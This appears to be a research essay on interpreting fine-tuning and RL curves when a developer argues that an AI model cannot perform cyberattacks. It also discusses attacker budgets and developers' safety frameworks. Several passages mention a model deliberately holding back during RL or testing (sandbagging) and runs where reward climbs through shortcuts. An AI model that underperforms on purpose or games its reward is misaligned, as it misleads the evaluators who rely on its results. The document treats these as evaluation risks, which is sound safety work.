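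Even before training, an evaluator can use shorter versions of a task to help tell whether a model fails because the task is long or because it lacks a skill. Suppose a model finishes 59% of five-step exercises and 35% of ten-step ones. Both results fit a 90% chance of getting each step right, which predicts 12% success on 20 steps and 1.5% on 40. If the model does about that well, length is enough to explain its low scores on the long exercises. If it fails every one of 100 twenty-step exercises, they probably require something the shorter ones don't.

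Training on easier versions is a stronger test, but a failure is hard to interpret because results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Huang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which RL helped most on problems just beyond what the model could already do, while training on easier or harder problems plateaued early. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available level, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. They tested this only on finding paths in networks, so mixing levels may work less well for hacking, where harder exercises often need new techniques.

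### More seeds and longer runs

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to whole runs. If three runs with different random seeds all stay flat, up to 63% of such runs could still take off within the same number of steps. Ten flat runs lower that upper bound to 26%. A single takeoff shows that the flat runs had not reached the model's limit.

Random seeds matter most when successes are rare. Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their mathematics runs three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, but their model succeeded often from the start. If each rollout had a one-in-a-million chance of success, only about 54% of runs with 768,000 rollouts would contain any successes.

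An evaluator can use the training log to judge whether a longer run is worthwhile. In the one-parameter model of policy gradient, the success rate doubles about halfway to takeoff. Suppose a run with 768 rollouts per step has 16 successes in its first 200 steps and 34 in the next 200. The model then predicts takeoff near step 500. At step 400 the success rate would be only 0.04%, so a held-out test of a few hundred attempts would probably show no successes. The counts are small and the model is crude, but the increase would give the evaluator a good reason to continue the run.

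If the log contains no successes, extending the run only adds more samples from an unchanged model, as in Prakash and Buvanesh's longest runs. Changing the training data is a better use of the money.

### Why a fitted curve can't supply the ceiling

An evaluator might try to avoid a longer run by fitting an S-shaped curve to the existing scores and reading off its ceiling. A common choice is the logistic curve

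score = A / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/s)),

where t is the training step, A the ceiling, m the midpoint and s the number of steps that sets how gradual the rise is. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is nearly

score ≈ A · e^(−m/s) · e^(t/s).

The early scores determine s and the product A · e^(−m/s), but not the ceiling A or the midpoint m separately. A curve with five times the ceiling looks the same early on if its midpoint comes s · ln 5 steps later, which is about 80 steps when s = 50.

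| Step | Ceiling 20%, midpoint at step 500 | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at step 580 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| 400 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 10% | 17% |
| 600 | 18% | 60% |
| 800 | 20% | 99% |

An evaluator would need about five million attempts to tell the two curves apart at step 300, but a hundred would be plenty by step 600. The formula that Khatri and colleagues use, with compute instead of steps, has the same problem. Far below the midpoint, the gain is nearly (A − R₀) · (C / C_mid)^B, so a higher ceiling A can always offset a later midpoint C_mid and leave the early gains almost unchanged.

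*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting a local slope, the gain in score for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of estimating a ceiling. It does this because most of its RL runs covered only the early part of the curve.

Cheng and colleagues did fit ceilings, but one of their fits shows that a fitted ceiling can mean very little. For a model trained by RL on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on one test was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint was near the end of the data. For a model trained on both mathematics and code, the ceiling was 90.4% and the midpoint came at about a seventh of the compute. Cheng and colleagues warn that neither figure establishes a long-run ceiling.

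Fitted ceilings are more reliable once the curve has clearly bent. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) removed the last 30% of the data from a long run, and the estimated ceiling fell by only 1.6%. Even then, the estimate depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half of their longest run and correctly predicted a ceiling near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early part.

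As a simple check, an evaluator can fix the ceiling at several values, such as 20%, 50% and 100%, and fit the rest of the curve each time. If all of them fit about equally well, the data don't show where the ceiling is. On a true plateau, where the score is zero at every test, any ceiling will fit.

### Rises that mislead

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is, which can help hide a stall. If such errors raise the average score, an evaluator may conclude that the training worked and that the tasks still at zero are beyond the model.

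A run can stall because the model can earn reward by a shortcut. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To catch this, evaluators should track success separately from the other parts of the reward and read some of the rollouts that earned the most. In a hacking exercise, for instance, the rollouts might show that the agent found the target string in a file the organisers left behind by accident.

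Real success may rise even when the reward contributes little. Huang and colleagues cite findings that RL can improve scores noticeably even with spurious rewards, which don't reflect whether an answer is correct. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the run with random rewards. If the score rises as much as before, the original run probably brought out an ability the model already had. That ability still counts against an inability argument, but the run is poor evidence of how well the model learns from success.

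Overfitting raises scores only on the training tasks, as happened late in Normann and colleagues' runs. Held-out tasks of the same type will reveal some of this overfitting. To find out whether the skill extends to other types of task, the evaluator also needs to test the model on types that were absent from training.

Contamination, where the model remembers public challenges from pretraining, is harder to detect. An evaluator can check whether the model is reciting the old answer by replacing the hidden string with a new one, as Bradway and colleagues' generator does every time. The model could still remember the method, so newly written challenges are better.

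Scores on small tests can rise by chance alone. *What Broke & Why* reports that the ranking in one comparison changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. If the true success rate is 30%, a score from 36 attempts will often be off by 8 percentage points or more.

Finally, a model might hold back during RL, so treating a flat curve as its limit also assumes that it was really trying.

### Choosing the next test

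The table lists common observations, what each could mean and which test would best narrow down the explanation.

| Observation | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| No success in 300 attempts before training | The success chance is anywhere from zero to about 1% | Make more attempts, and use hinted ones to estimate a lower limit |
| RL is flat and almost no group contains a success | The checker is faulty, or the task is too hard to start on | Check a known solution, then try a warm start, hints or easier tasks |
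| RL is flat although many groups on the target task are mixed | Overfitting, a weak RL method or a real limit | Add new training tasks and change the RL settings |
| The final score is flat but attempts get further | Learning that the final score hides, or easy partial credit | Continue, and see whether later milestones improve too |
| The model succeeds with hints but not without them | It relies on the hints, or training was too short | Use less revealing hints and withdraw them gradually |
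| The score takes off after a warm start | The earlier run had stalled | Test the model after SFT alone to separate the two gains |
| One seed takes off and the others stay flat | The flat runs had stalled | Extend the flat runs |
| An S-curve fits the scores, but they haven't levelled off | Almost any ceiling | Train past the bend before estimating a ceiling |
| Reward rises but held-out success doesn't | A shortcut, overfitting or easy partial credit | Read the best-rewarded rollouts and plot success separately |
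| Held-out success rises on public tasks | A new skill, or remembered solutions | Test on newly written tasks |
| The score stays flat after several kinds of help | A real limit, unsuitable help or a model that held back | Find the step where attempts fail and get expert demonstrations of it |

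## What can a developer claim from a flat curve?

If the score stays flat even after warm starts, hints, easier tasks and longer runs, the curve directly supports only a claim about the training that produced it. An inability argument needs a claim about what other people could do with the model, which also depends on their money, data and access.

### Where fine-tuning enters the inability case

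The template by Goemans and colleagues breaks the argument for a system's cyber safety into claims that all have to hold.

1. Releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, from either familiar or new kinds of attack.
2. For familiar attacks, the system doesn't raise any attacker to a higher level of skill. One such attacker might be a data analyst with no security training who targets a power or water network.
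3. CTF exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws are good stand-ins for those attacks, and the pass mark reflects how well people at each level of skill do.
4. The system scores below the pass mark.
5. The testers brought out the system's full ability. They tried hard enough, and the system did not deliberately underperform.

Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. Neither works well once the weights are public.

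Fine-tuning curves are evidence about whether the testers tried hard enough. Goemans and colleagues say testers fall short if they do less than the attacker could foreseeably do, so the same curve may be good enough when the attacker is a disgruntled employee but not when it is a state. Their template counts SFT as supporting evidence. Its examples of the best current methods are SFT, prompting and software around the model. They don't include RL, which a safety case written today would have to cover.

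The template suggests a conservative pass mark in case attackers have better data than the developer, so that a modest later gain would not matter. That suits SFT curves, which mostly rise gradually. It gives little protection against a takeoff like the one on Sun and colleagues' HAS puzzles, because no sensible pass mark leaves room for a jump of that size.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of a safety case. They took a seven-part fragment of the template, treated the parts as independent and assumed that all must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer needs 99.3% confidence in each part. If one of seven such parts is the claim that the fine-tuning was sufficient, and the developer is only 80% sure of it, overall confidence drops to 77%, even with 99.3%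 confidence in each of the other six.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several lines of evidence for the same claim might help. SFT and RL partly provide this, because poor demonstrations limit SFT and rare successes limit RL. A model that deliberately avoids succeeding would also limit RL more than SFT. But badly chosen tasks or poor tools would limit both methods, so two flat curves are weaker evidence than two independent results.

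### Three claims of different strength

A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. The table lists three claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence from SFT | Evidence from RL |
|---|---|---|
| This training at this budget gave no gain | Scores on new tasks before and after, with the number and source of the demonstrations | The same scores, with the number of rollouts, the random seeds and the successes on each task |
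| No attacker with stated means will do better | Demonstrations at least as good as the attacker could get, and a score that stops rising as their number grows | Runs longer than the attacker could afford, some after a warm start, with many successes to learn from on the hard tasks |
| The model cannot acquire the skill | Failure even with expert demonstrations of every part of the task | Failure with every reward, mix of tasks and budget |

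Even the claim about a single training run needs a margin of error. If a model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts both before and after training, the 95% interval for the change is about 11 percentage points either way. The developer can rule out a gain of 15 points but not one of 5.

A flat SFT curve alone can't support the claim about attackers, which an inability case needs. An attacker may have better demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software flaws. An attacker can also use RL, which helped Kong and colleagues' model when SFT did not.

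A flat RL curve does not show that the agent can't learn the skill, because an attacker with good demonstrations may be able to avoid the plateau by training on them first. The developer therefore needs to try SFT alone, RL alone, and the two in sequence, since a competent attacker would probably combine them.

A developer can't realistically show that the model could never acquire the skill, and an inability case doesn't require it. With unlimited data and computing power, an attacker could retrain the whole network, and the developer's fine-tuning results would hardly matter.

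### What attackers can afford

Goemans and colleagues assign a budget to each type of attacker. Attackers ranging from novices to security professionals with up to ten years' experience have at most $1,000. A moderately resourced state, or a company that sells intrusions, spends $1 million to $10 million and several months on an operation. The best-resourced states spend $10 million to $1 billion and take years.

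The seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss belongs in the middle group. If OpenAI's run used that much effort, we can infer a good deal from its result about ordinary criminals, but much less about the best-resourced states.

A small budget can pay for a lot of training. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann and colleagues put the cost of training their 4-billion-parameter agent at roughly $121. At that price, $1,000 would pay for eight runs and $1 million for more than 8,000. They estimate that the agent costs about 83 times less per success than Claude Opus 4.7, so the training pays for itself after roughly 700 successes. The demonstrations it was trained on came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model. The group has released its code, data and trained models, so others don't have to repeat its search for a method that works.

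But $121 is the cost of improving a narrow skill at which the model already succeeded in 41% of attempts before training. Training a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would cost far more, as would training a much larger one.

The cost of getting past a plateau can also fall after release. Suppose an attacker would need $10 million of RL on release day.

- A stronger open model appears, and its demonstrations raise the initial success rate tenfold. In the one-parameter model, that shortens the wait about tenfold, so the cost falls to about $1 million.
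- A better RL method needs a quarter as many rollouts, as POPO did compared with DAPO. The cost falls to $250,000.
- The price of computing power halves, and the cost falls to $125,000.

These savings may overlap in practice. Still, a skill that only a state could afford to train when the model was released might later become affordable for a well-funded criminal group, even though the model hasn't changed.

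### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, commits the company to estimate the full ability that the attacker in its threat model could bring out of a model. One example it gives is fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability, and reassesses its evaluations as methods improve. An existing model comes under the policy again if OpenAI releases its weights or lets customers fine-tune it, and the earlier assessment no longer fits.

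OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for Californian and European law, repeats the lower-bound rule and adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a danger threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. The company also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. For a flat curve, sensible conditions would include the release of a stronger open model that could serve as a teacher, or a takeoff when someone else trains a similar model.

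Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When Google's testers estimate what people could build with a model, they add software around it, extra computing power during use and "other augmentations". That passage doesn't mention fine-tuning. Google reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the model's risk. It also reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

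An alert threshold works best when ability rises gradually from one assessment to the next. Tests of Google's own versions would not detect a sudden rise in ability in an outsider's copy, although Google also monitors its models' use and incidents after release.

In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. METR (2025) published the text of a framework written to fit that code. The framework calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and specific trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations. Staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute helped write the template by Goemans and colleagues, but it is a proof of concept and is not binding.

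These rules describe sufficient effort in words such as "state-of-the-art" and "appropriate", but don't set a number of rollouts or demonstrations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness more widely when it scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but a broken promise to make an "appropriate" effort would be hard to prove.

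### From inability to safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but for hacking that confidence lasted only a few months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The scores come from different models, so they don't form a fine-tuning curve, but they show how quickly a low score can become outdated. OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model could reach the High level in hacking.

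In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had classified earlier systems one level lower, as High, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). A model at the Critical level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

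OpenAI therefore now relies on safeguards for its strongest hosted models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security measures as the three main ones. They also apply during training. OpenAI monitors all RL runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the monitored activity. Training a model to hack as well as it can would be such a run, so collecting evidence for an inability case now takes more compute too.

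Google still accepts inability as sufficient when a model stays below all of its thresholds. If a model passes a critical threshold, Google requires safeguards and a safety case before outside release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 similarly allowed release if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a long section on published Risk Reports and their external review. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request such reviews. Reviewers with access to the training logs could check whether a flat RL run contained enough successes to learn from.

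Developers who publish weights have fewer options, because they can't monitor other people's copies. They can argue that the model lacks the skill, or that it adds little to what other open models already offer. Wallace and colleagues warn that the comparison with other models can mislead if every developer uses it, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. They also expect that continued progress may eventually require models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and more spending on protecting society from attacks.

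### Is the developer's best run a fair upper estimate?

Some developers treat their own best effort as a reasonable upper estimate, because few outsiders can match it. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods and the software that trains its reasoning models. Google argues this way about AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups' effort to greatly exceed its own. But for other risks, Google assumes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into bringing out a dangerous ability than Google puts into testing for it.

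A flat curve from one run of limited length can't rule out a later takeoff. But this objection applies to a flat curve of any length, so it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop. The training log is a better guide to that decision.

A developer can fairly easily defend its estimate for a hosted model. Outsiders can fine-tune the model only through the developer's own service, if it offers one. The developer can cap the amount of training, inspect the data and close accounts. It can test with ten times the training any customer could buy, and restrict access if the estimate proves wrong. The estimate fails if someone steals the weights, so it also depends on the developer's security. The developer's own later training can also cause a takeoff, which is a reason to retest every major update.

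The objection is much stronger for an open-weight model, because many groups can try for as long as they like and only one has to succeed. If 200 groups fine-tune the model and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a method that works, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Real groups copy one another, so their chances aren't independent, but the developer's estimate still has to cover the most successful outsider, who may do far better than a typical one.

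### When a claim expires

Feakins describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, so the case has to allow for future improvements in data, methods and hardware.

A developer can use the margin of effort to estimate roughly how long a claim can last. If the developer spends ten times as much on fine-tuning as the attacker could, and the cost of getting the same result halves every year, the margin lasts about 3.3 years. If the cost falls by two-thirds every year, it lasts about 2.1 years. A new teacher model could eliminate the margin immediately by making a warm start possible. A claim therefore needs both an end date and a list of events that would cancel it.

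For example, a developer might report that after SFT on 500 expert demonstrations, it ran RL three times with a million rollouts each, and that success on new tasks rose by less than five percentage points. If the logs contained many successes on the hard tasks, it could add that it expects no attacker with less than $1 million to do better within a year, unless an open model appears that can already solve those tasks. If one appears, the developer can retest its own model. It can also add safeguards if it hosts the model. If it has released the weights, it can warn defenders, but people can keep using the copies they downloaded.
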